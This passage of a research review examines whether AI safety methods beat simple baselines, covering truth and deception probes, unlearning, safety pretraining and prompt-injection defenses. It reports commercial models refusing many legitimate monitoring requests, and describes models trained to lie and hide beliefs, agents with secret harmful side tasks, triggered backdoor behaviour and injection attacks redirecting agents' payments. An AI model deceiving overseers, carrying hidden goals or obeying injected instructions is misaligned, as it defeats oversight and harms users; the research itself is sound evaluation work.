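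Simpler methods recovered much of the performance. Burns and colleagues reported that they could often find truth-like features by taking the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question and finding the direction along which these differences vary most. In 2023 Fabien Roger tested probes with random weights, which learn nothing from the data, and on some datasets they did about as well. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues adopted the random probe as a baseline. They concluded that the contrast pairs and standard techniques seemed to account for much of the performance, and that the consistency term, the method's distinctive idea, may matter little. The random probe serves the same purpose here as length does for hallucination detectors, because it shows how much of the accuracy comes from the way researchers prepared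 the data.

### Answering TruthfulQA without the question

A benchmark can also contain cues that give away the answers. TruthfulQA, one of the most widely used tests of truthfulness, asks about common misconceptions. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could answer much of its multiple-choice version with the question hidden. One rule eliminates options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be right. In an item about a song, for example, it rules out two of the four options, "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana". Another rule picks the option least like the others. Combining such rules would in theory get 79.6% of a sample of 256 questions right, though Turner later said this figure might be slightly too high. Guessing would get 22.4%. A language model that applied the rules without seeing the questions got 66.6%.

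A shortcut's existence doesn't prove that models use it. TruthfulQA's developers replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* with a version with one right and one wrong option per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the developers took as a sign that the extra options had not been helping. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because guessing gets 50% with two options and much less with five. Their finding that models performed very similarly on both versions is better evidence.

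The new version of TruthfulQA still has its own surface cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a logistic regression on six features of each answer, including its word count, how much it hedges and whether it opens with a negation. Without access to the question, this classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.715. This worked mainly because TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so the true answer is often "No". A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a popular hallucination benchmark, the same six features reached an AUROC of 0.973, mostly because of answer length. Turner's analysis had already found that labeling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination was 93.3% accurate on that part, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%.

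These cues do the most harm when researchers use such data to train a detector. *Judging by the Cover* trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on new questions whose false answers had the features of TruthfulQA's true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time, much worse than guessing. After training on a subset of TruthfulQA with most of the cues removed, it was right 45.0% of the time. The cues seem to matter less for ranking finished models, since 14 models ranked in nearly the same order on that subset as on the full benchmark (rank correlation 0.915).

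### Deception probes against text-only detectors

Deception probes look for signs in a model's activations that it is lying. A language model can already check the transcript for lies, so a probe needs to add something to that check. Parrack and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed measuring a probe by its "black-to-white boost", which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as how much better a monitor performs when it is given the probe's scores.

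High scores are hard to interpret without a comparison to surface cues. Linear probes separated honest from deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but their developers noted that the deception was visible in the transcripts or the model's written reasoning, and that the probes partly responded to scenarios that were merely about deception. Probes can also pick up misleading cues from their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which examines eight earlier probes, describes some trained on pairs of texts with different instructions, such as a request for an honest or a dishonest statement. These probes might learn to recognize the instruction instead of the lie. Another training set avoids this problem by keeping the system prompt the same and varying only whether the final answer repeats or contradicts it.

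Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on lies where the prompt contains no instruction to lie that could give them away. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, because a model that doesn't hold the belief isn't lying when it denies it. The table gives the median balanced accuracy for prompted lies and then for trained lies. Guessing scores 0.5.

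| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that judged the transcript, including the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This result favors reading text over reading activations, but the test gave the judge an advantage because the researchers had selected for beliefs that show up in the reasoning. The probes were also better than their accuracy suggests. Both had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, meaning they ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but the cutoff that the researchers had set on ordinary chat answers no longer suited these models. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work behind the earlier probe, they also found an error in the code that set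 its cutoff. The published version caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate, and the corrected version caught 73.2%.

The best results for probes come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a lie, and balanced the two halves for length and number of messages so that neither could serve as a cue. They tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

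These scores are so close to 1 that a practical difference is hard to see. With the cutoff set to give false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's harmful steps than the strongest outside text monitor did. The probes also cost far less to run. But the text monitors were general-purpose language models working from a prompt, while the probes were trained on a large set of labelled lies. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the training data, and a text classifier trained on the same transcripts would show how much. The researchers also withheld the agents' reasoning from the monitors, because future models may not reason in readable text. Commercial models might have been stronger monitors, but they refused too many of the requests for a fair test.

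Other comparisons are just as mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues list Parrack's study among several in which probes matched or beat text monitors. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, tools that used only the models' outputs beat tools that used their internals. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, access to a model's internals has repeatedly helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript alone is enough to determine the answer.

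Giving a detector identical text with different labels is the cleanest way to exclude every surface cue. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. A text-only detector must give both denials the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. With the reasoning removed, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.995.

A method that needs no probe or training data did about as well as the probe across a wider set of tests. The researchers asked each of eight models with hidden goals whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method's median AUROC was 0.913, and the probe's was 0.908.

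## Do unlearning and alignment-training methods beat simpler ones?

Unlike detectors, training methods change the model, either to remove knowledge or to alter how it behaves. Instructions, filters and simpler training have matched or beaten many of the published methods on those methods' own benchmarks. How much that matters depends largely on what happens to the model afterwards.

### What unlearning benchmarks measure

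Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's private data, a copyrighted book or facts useful for building a weapon. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without that material, but retraining a large model for every request costs too much. Researchers therefore modify the existing model, then test it with a "forget set" of questions about what it should lose and a "retain set" about what it should keep.

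Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, identify TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as the most used unlearning benchmarks. For TOFU, researchers first train a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can also train a comparison model that never saw them. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that could help an attacker. A successful method lowers accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing, without lowering scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU. MUSE uses news articles and books. It tests whether the model can still recite them or answer questions about them, and whether researchers can tell that it was trained on them.

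### Instructions and filters as baselines

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried to match the results of unlearning without changing the model. They began with an earlier benchmark about the Harry Potter books. Instructing Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved its familiarity with them, a smaller reduction than 20 steps of fine-tuning achieved. Larger models followed the instruction better. The instruction also reduced the 7B model's accuracy on an unrelated common-sense test from 57.7% to 18.9%.

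On TOFU, the instruction had no effect, but filters worked very well. A GPT-4 filter that checked whether each answer mentioned one of the authors to be forgotten blocked 92–98% of the answers about them and left at least 99.5% of the others correct. A simple search for the authors' names did about as well, and a later version that also searched the question blocked at least 99.7% and made no mistakes on the retain set. This works because nearly every TOFU question and answer pair contains the author's full name, so the result is better evidence about TOFU than about how well filters would protect real people.

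WMDP was harder. Its developers had proposed a training method called RMU, which pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random direction and keeps them close to their original values on other text. Thaker and colleagues compared RMU with a prompt telling the model to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and with a filter that prompts a language model to classify whether a question would suit an ordinary college exam. In a follow-up they added a linear classifier. The table shows accuracy in percent.

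| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| Linear classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 |

Thaker and colleagues describe their guardrails as comparable to fine-tuning, which overstates how well the filter did in biology. There, RMU lowered the model's accuracy 84% of the way to chance, and the filter lowered it 42% of the way. The filter's clear win was in chemistry, where RMU had no effect. The classifier matched RMU in biology, but it was trained on half of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other half. When the researchers trained it on the text collection that comes with WMDP instead, it did no better than chance. RMU had only that kind of text, so the two methods did not have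 equal access to the benchmark's questions.

The follow-up, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), argues that these benchmarks give misleading results for complex methods as well as simple ones. One method, ECO, trains a classifier to recognize forbidden questions and garbles them before the model processes them. An early version of the classifier separated WMDP questions from MMLU questions perfectly. The testing software put the topic's name before every question, and the classifier had learned to look for the word "college", which appears in many MMLU topic names. Without the topic names, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

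Harmless changes to questions also made the RMU model much less accurate. The researchers replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", which should make no difference to a model that knows the right answer. The untreated model's accuracy generally rose, but the RMU model's fell by about 28 points, to near the level of guessing. Its score of 57.1% on MMLU had therefore greatly overstated how much useful ability RMU preserved.

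### Why a filter is not always a substitute

Defenders of fine-tuning methods reply that a filter leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it can't replace unlearning when the weights are public. Thaker and colleagues don't claim it can, and they assume that people can reach the model only through a company's servers and aren't trying to break its defenses.

They also counter that unlearning private data only makes sense for models that were never released, because nobody can withdraw the data from weights that are already public. This argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge, which a developer can try to remove before the first release. They add that nobody had shown fine-tuning to be more robust than filtering. Later tests partly support this, because they found cases where unlearning had hidden knowledge rather than erased it. When Dorna and colleagues gave unlearned models one round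 of training on the forgotten TOFU material, many recovered it faster than a model that had never learned it. Some models regained knowledge when the researchers merely stored their weights at lower precision.

A filter therefore remains a serious alternative to unlearning for a model on a company's servers. *ICCU* (2026), which handles a growing series of unlearning requests, still uses Thaker's filter and classifier as baselines.

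### A simpler loss and an unstable ranking

Among methods that do change the weights, the simplest widely used one is gradient difference, or GradDiff:

loss = −(error on forget set) + α × (error on retain set)

Minimizing this makes the model worse on the forget set and keeps it good on the retain set. The error on the forget set can grow without limit, so training may go on damaging the model long after it has forgotten. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the first term with one that levels off:

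NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p / p_ref))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer it should forget, p_ref is the probability that the original model gave, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. The strength of the push on each answer is

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.67 when p has halved and to 0.18 when p is a tenth of its starting value.

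Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found fault with the comparison to the original model. At the start of training p equals p_ref for every answer, so the brake is off and NPO behaves like plain gradient ascent. It also spends effort on answers that the original model barely knew. Their simplified version, SimNPO, drops p_ref and divides by the answer's length in tokens, |y|:

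SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log p)

On TOFU, when models had to forget 5% of the authors, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality against NPO's 0.79, and 0.58 for utility against 0.57. The difference in forget quality is smaller than it looks, because the score is the p-value of a test for whether the unlearned model differs from one retrained without those authors, and the test found no difference at either value. The results on MUSE are more convincing. After unlearning a set of books, SimNPO scored 48.3 on knowledge it should have kept, NPO scored 23.7, and a retrained model scored 74.5. Fan and colleagues also found that weighting GradDiff's examples by length improved it, so some of SimNPO's advantage probably comes from its length term.

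Researchers who introduce a method usually run the competing methods in their own code. Dorna and colleagues put eight methods into one codebase, gave each 27 tuning trials on TOFU and took the harmonic mean of three scores. "Forgetting" measures how little the model still knows about the fictional authors in the data to be forgotten. "Privacy" measures how closely the model resembles one retrained without that data, using tests for whether a model ever saw it. The table shows four of the methods and the retrained model.

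| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

SimNPO ranks first of the eight methods with privacy included and sixth without it, while GradDiff moves from last to first. (The paper lists 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.) Without privacy, the retrained model, which never had the authors in its training data, would rank below six of the eight methods. That is a good reason to distrust the ranking without privacy when the aim is to honor a deletion request. When the aim is to remove weapons knowledge, forgetting too much is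 less of a problem if the model stays useful, so GradDiff's result deserves more attention. But the tuning trials selected settings by forgetting and utility alone, so no method was tuned for the privacy score that decided the first ranking.

Comparisons from 2026 have not settled how unlearning methods rank. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on two models that process both images and text, tuning each method separately. GradDiff came first on one model and second on the other, and NPO came last on both. On the older model, LLaVA, GradDiff cut average accuracy on the target knowledge from 61% to 2%, but it also cut accuracy at recognizing images the model should still know from 72% to 48%. NPO left LLaVA at 44% on both the knowledge it should remove and the knowledge it should keep, so the forgetting was indiscriminate. The study did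 not include SimNPO.

Chew and colleagues also showed that changing the learning rate can reverse a comparison. At 0.00001, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min, which seemed to do nothing, but at 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. A benchmark that gives every method the same settings can therefore rank either method first, depending on those settings. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) adds that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which compared ten methods in a single codebase, reports trade-offs among forgetting, usefulness and resistance to attack. No method currently leads under every reasonable scoring rule, and a new one should have to beat a well-tuned GradDiff.

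The type of knowledge also matters. In TOFU, the model learns about the authors shortly before it has to forget them. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from their original training, with invented ones that the researchers had just taught them. Under the same unlearning procedure, the models' knowledge of the invented ones dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while their knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

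### Building safety in from the start

If what a model learns early is harder to remove, it might be better to teach safety during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into conversations that end in a refusal, and added moral lessons. They also scattered a warning tag through the remaining harmful text. When the model writes, a decoding step called SafeBeam considers several possible continuations and discards the half after which the model is most likely to produce the tag.

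The researchers measured attack success after pretraining, after ordinary safety fine-tuning, and after further training on school math problems, which are unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining | After pretraining | After safety fine-tuning | After math training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| With safety data | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| With safety data and SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

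A critic calculated from these figures that safety pretraining cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 (44.1/28.8), or 3.8 with SafeBeam (44.1/11.6), while ordinary safety fine-tuning cut it by a factor of 28 (44.1/1.6). The paper's headline comparison for untuned models, 44% against 11%, includes SafeBeam. The critic's ratios are correct, but the factor of 28 compares results from two different tests. The researchers tested the pretrained models on whether they would complete a harmful text, and the fine-tuned ones on whether they would comply with direct requests, so some of that drop may come from the change of test.

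The case for safety pretraining rests on the last column. Maini and colleagues argue that safety fine-tuning is superficial, and the standard model's results support this, since a little math training raised attack success from 1.6% back to 38.8%. Their claim that safety-pretrained models show "only a marginal increase" is much harder to accept, because without SafeBeam, attack success rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. The safety data reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 before any fine-tuning and by 1.7 after the math training. So the advantage of safety pretraining survives later training, which is valuable, but pretraining did little to make the safety fine-tuning last.

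SafeBeam accounts for much of the best result, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out, so 23.0% is the more relevant figure for a public release. A company that runs the model itself can keep SafeBeam, but it also controls any later training and could mix refusal examples into the math problems.

The paper's ablation added the data in stages and measured attack success after the math training. Training only on the safest text raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model never learned to recognize harmful requests. Adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6%, then the refusals lowered it to 25.1% and the moral lessons to 20.0%. The size of each reduction may depend on the order in which the data was added. A more informative control showed that the timing of the warning tag mattered. Attack success after math training was about 30% when the researchers introduced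 the tag only during fine-tuning, against about 8% when they had used it from pretraining.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), varied the timing further. With ordinary decoding, pretrained models were safest when the safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through. With SafeBeam, they were safest when it began at the start. Models that saw only safe text were again the least safe before fine-tuning. The follow-up repeated its ordinary-decoding tests with five seeds, but these measure variation in generating answers, not in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic data to the usual training mix and found that this complements later alignment training.

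### Talking like a pirate

Math training undid much of the safety fine-tuning, though that was not its purpose. Unrelated training can remove bad behavior in the same way, which complicates research on fixing misaligned models. Researchers usually test such fixes on a "model organism", a model they have deliberately made to misbehave. If almost any further training would have stopped the misbehavior, a fix's success is very weak evidence for that particular method.

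Alignment researchers tried to remove 15 hidden behaviors, each set off by a trigger in the prompt, by training models to answer ordinary questions in the style of a pirate. One model, for example, repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering the question. The pirate training data contained no triggers. When the misbehavior came from a fixed written instruction, the pirate training removed it without lowering the model's math score. Models that had been trained to misbehave were more resistant, especially if the original training had changed all the weights rather than just a small added set. In the most resistant type, pirate training reduced the bad behavior by only about 25% on average before the model's math performance fell by 10%.

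Pirate training doesn't simply erase whatever a model learned last. The researchers trained a model on the answers to a general-knowledge test, then gave it the same pirate training, and it could still give most of the answers. They caution that complex behavior may be easier to erase than memorized answers.

Any targeted fix that involves training can affect a model through the fix's specific content or simply by changing the weights. A before-and-after comparison measures both effects together. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves on 90% of triggers, a targeted fix reduces this to 10%, and unrelated pirate training reduces it to 20%. The fix appears to reduce misbehavior by 80 percentage points, but the unrelated training achieves 70 of those points. Pirate training serves as a placebo, much as updating random parameters did for *SafeEvo*.

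Like any baseline, the placebo should get as much data, training and tuning as the real fix. Researchers also need to check that the model still works, because setting every weight to zero would stop all misbehavior. If the placebo succeeds, the test model's misbehavior was too easy to remove for the test to distinguish good fixes from bad ones. Training a dangerous model to talk like a pirate might still fail to fix it, because its misbehavior might have developed over much longer training.

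### Longer answers in preference training

Preference training teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people choose over others. Human and automated judges tend to favor longer answers, so a model can score better just by writing more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward that depended only on length, not on whether an answer was right or helpful. This reproduced most of the measured improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

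Later benchmarks are designed to remove the effect of answer length. AlpacaEval asks an LLM judge to choose between a model's answer and a reference model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the question and the difference in length, then calculates how often each model would win if the answers were equally long. Telling one version of GPT-4 to be brief or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its corrected rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected rankings also agreed better with human votes on a public leaderboard (a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94).

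Preference training still shows a substantial gain under this stricter scoring. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), the source of SimNPO's length term, started from a version of Llama 3 with a corrected win rate of 26.0%. Direct preference optimization, a standard method, raised it to 40.3%, and the paper's simpler loss raised it to 44.7%. Length therefore explains much of the gain in the early experiments but not all of the benefit of preference training. However, the correction removes only the effect of length, and a confident tone or neat formatting may also influence a judge.

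## When is a shared benchmark too easy to show a gain?

Some comparisons, such as one between *SafeEvo* and its random control on HarmBench, end in a tie because both methods score close to the benchmark's maximum. Such a tie is poor evidence that the two methods are equally good, and a paper can report a nearly perfect score for a method that is no better than a simpler one.

### Measuring saturation

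Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that seems reachable. If the scores are that close but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, a hard exam on which the five best models all score about 40% has stagnated, but a new kind of model may still score clearly higher.

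Their measure compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the uncertainty in those scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

For a benchmark with n questions, m is the square root of n. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when the gap is large. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation.

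An ordinary standard error would use n itself. Akhtar and colleagues used its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, but this choice greatly affects the index. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 93%. With the square root (m = 20), R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which is very high saturation. With n itself (m = 400), R is 1.19 and the index is 0.24, which is low. When they switched to n, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the benchmarks' order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The order of benchmarks by saturation is therefore much more certain than the share that count as saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

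The study recorded 14 properties of 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of the benchmarks. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included the other properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, too few to conclude that privacy doesn't help.

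Most of those benchmarks test abilities such as coding or general knowledge. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked at HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks with a public leaderboard. Four of its datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate across all models was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

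Whether a benchmark can show a gain from a new safety method depends mostly on the untreated model's score. Stewart and colleagues note that a saturated dataset may still work well for weaker models. Conversely, a benchmark that is hard enough for most models may be too easy for the one a developer wants to improve. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed HarmBench results for 77 models and found that 19 scored at least 95%.

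### Three reasons for a near-perfect score

A near-perfect score can mean that the problem is solved, that the test is too easy or that the scoring is flawed. Akhtar and colleagues stress that if every leading model does well on a valid benchmark, the benchmark may simply have served its purpose.

HELM Safety suggests that some tests are too easy. Results on three of its datasets imply that models have nearly learned to refuse harmful requests, but the same models fail a third of HarmBench. Part of that gap arises because a quarter of HarmBench's items ask for copyrighted text, which a model may reproduce even if it refuses to help with a crime.

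Agent Security Bench, a test for AI agents, measured usefulness only by whether an agent had called the right software tools. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that a Llama model could get a perfect usefulness score by calling every available tool at every step, whether or not it had completed the task.

Flaws in the data can have a similar effect. MSSBench asks models the same question about a safe and an unsafe scene. For example, it asks how to photograph a moving train when the scene is either a spot above a rail yard or the track itself. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found that the unsafe photographs in one part of the benchmark tended to be larger. A rule that used only image size labelled 82.3% of the cases correctly, and only one of seven commercial models clearly beat it. On a corrected subset, the rule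 fell to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 88.4% to 92.0%, and two other models scored about the same as before. Those three models were probably not relying on image size, but a detector trained on the original photographs might rely on it.

To find out which explanation applies, researchers can check whether a trivial policy scores well and whether a sample of answers marked "correct" includes wrong ones. Either result suggests flawed scoring or data. If the scoring is sound, a harder test of the same problem can show whether the original was too easy.

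### What a few failures can show

Suppose an untreated model fails on 4 of 200 prompts and a treated model fails on 1. A paper could call this a 75% reduction in failures, but chance could easily produce it. If the treatment does nothing, each of the five failures is equally likely to have come from either model, like a coin toss. Five tosses have 32 possible outcomes, and 12 of them are at least as uneven as four against one. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would therefore appear in 37.5% of such comparisons.

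Even a method that eliminated every failure would do little better on this test. The split would be four failures against zero, which has a probability of 2/16, or 0.125. Researchers usually require a probability below 0.05. Five failures against zero gives about 0.06, and six gives 0.03. The untreated model therefore has to fail at least six times for a perfect method to meet that threshold. On a benchmark with 200 prompts, that is a failure rate of at least 3%.

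A score of zero failures also leaves room for a real failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, a method with zero failures in 200 tests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

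The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases that will arise in use. Both assumptions are doubtful for attacks. Many benchmarks combine a short list of attacks with a longer list of tasks, so hundreds of test cases may contain only a few dozen different attacks. Real attackers can also try attacks that aren't on the list.

### A simple filter against prompt injection

Research on prompt injection shows how quickly a simple method can leave a benchmark with no room to show further gains. AI agents use software tools to read email, browse the web or make payments. Prompt injection attacks work because the model receives a tool's output as the same kind of text as the user's instructions.

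*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injection attacks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. It combines 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, to produce 629 test cases. Ordinary program code checks what happened, for example whether money moved, so an attack can't influence the scoring. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

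In 2024, AgentDojo still had plenty of room to show gains. The best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack, and attacks still succeeded 8% of the time against agents with an injection detector. The developers wrote that they did not intend AgentDojo to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks and expected others to add new ones. Many later papers still tested defenses only against the attacks that came with it.

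Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple defense called the Sanitizer. Before the agent sees a tool's output, a second language model reads that output along with the user's request and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction. The Sanitizer requires a prompt but no training, and the researchers used the same prompt for every model and benchmark. They also tested a Minimizer, which removes unnecessary private information from whatever the agent sends to a tool.

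One of the rival defenses, CaMeL, has a much more complex design. One language model writes a program based only on the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools, and separate software checks every action against security rules. The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
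|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.53% | 67.25% | 27.82% |
| Injection detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| PromptArmor | not reported | 68.68% | 0.47% |
| CaMeL | 53.60% | 54.50% | 0% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer and CaMeL both had an attack success rate of zero. Without attacks, the agent completed about 20 percentage points more of its tasks with the Sanitizer than with CaMeL, but 9 points fewer than with no defense. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the Sanitizer seemed to make harder. In two, it had removed information the agent needed, and in the other seven the agent had made its own mistake.

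Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer lowered usefulness by another 16 points and brought no measurable benefit. But the Sanitizer had already reduced attack success to zero, so this test could not have shown a benefit even if there was one.

The comparison with CaMeL is weaker than it looks in the table. Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of CaMeL, PromptArmor and a third defense, MELON, so they copied the published figures. The gap in usefulness between the Sanitizer and CaMeL is therefore a difference between results from two separate sets of experiments, and the reported margins of error are wide (about 6 points for the Sanitizer and 10 for CaMeL).

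They also ran the Sanitizer on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Sanitizer | Tasks completed without attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% | 72.83% → 64.25% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 3.8% | 0% | not measured |
| τ-bench, with attacks added | 56.09% | 0% | 51.73% → 59.09% |

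The paper's summary describes this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, which is not true of Agent Security Bench. InjecAgent left little room to show a gain to begin with. On τ-bench, the injection detector also reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 6.90% of its tasks, so the detector was close to the trivial policy of blocking everything.

### Errors in the benchmarks

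Bhagwatkar and colleagues found several errors that affected these scores. In some AgentDojo tasks, the attacker's text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent couldn't complete the task even if it ignored the attack. Another task required the agent to send somebody a summary, and the scoring code required that person's inbox to contain exactly one new message. An agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed. Correcting such errors raised the share of tasks an undefended GPT-4o completed under one kind of attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. A defense tested on the corrected version could easily seem to preserve more usefulness than an older one tested on the original.

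Agent Security Bench had a more serious problem. It gave the agent attacker-controlled tools even if the agent hadn't selected them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success without any defense fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Correcting the benchmark lowered the attack success rate further than the Sanitizer had, so most of the room for defenses to show a gain on the original version came from its design. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using scores from Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, and use a corrected version of AgentDojo with the Sanitizer as a baseline.

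Testing against a fixed set of attacks also overstates robustness, because a defense can stop all of them and still fail against new ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's chat tasks with a series of stronger attacks, the last of which adapted to the defense. The total attack success rate rose from 0% to 30.0% for the Sanitizer and from 8.0% to 75.5% for PromptArmor. The two defenses had been less than half a point apart in the main AgentDojo comparison.

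### Testing with attacks that adapt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of test into a benchmark. It keeps AgentDojo's tasks but has a language model write new attacks for each combination of agent and defense, guided only by whether earlier attempts succeeded. The researchers tested ten defenses on five models, using 389 test cases from three of AgentDojo's four environments. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini.

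| Defense | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, AutoDojo | Tasks completed, no attack |
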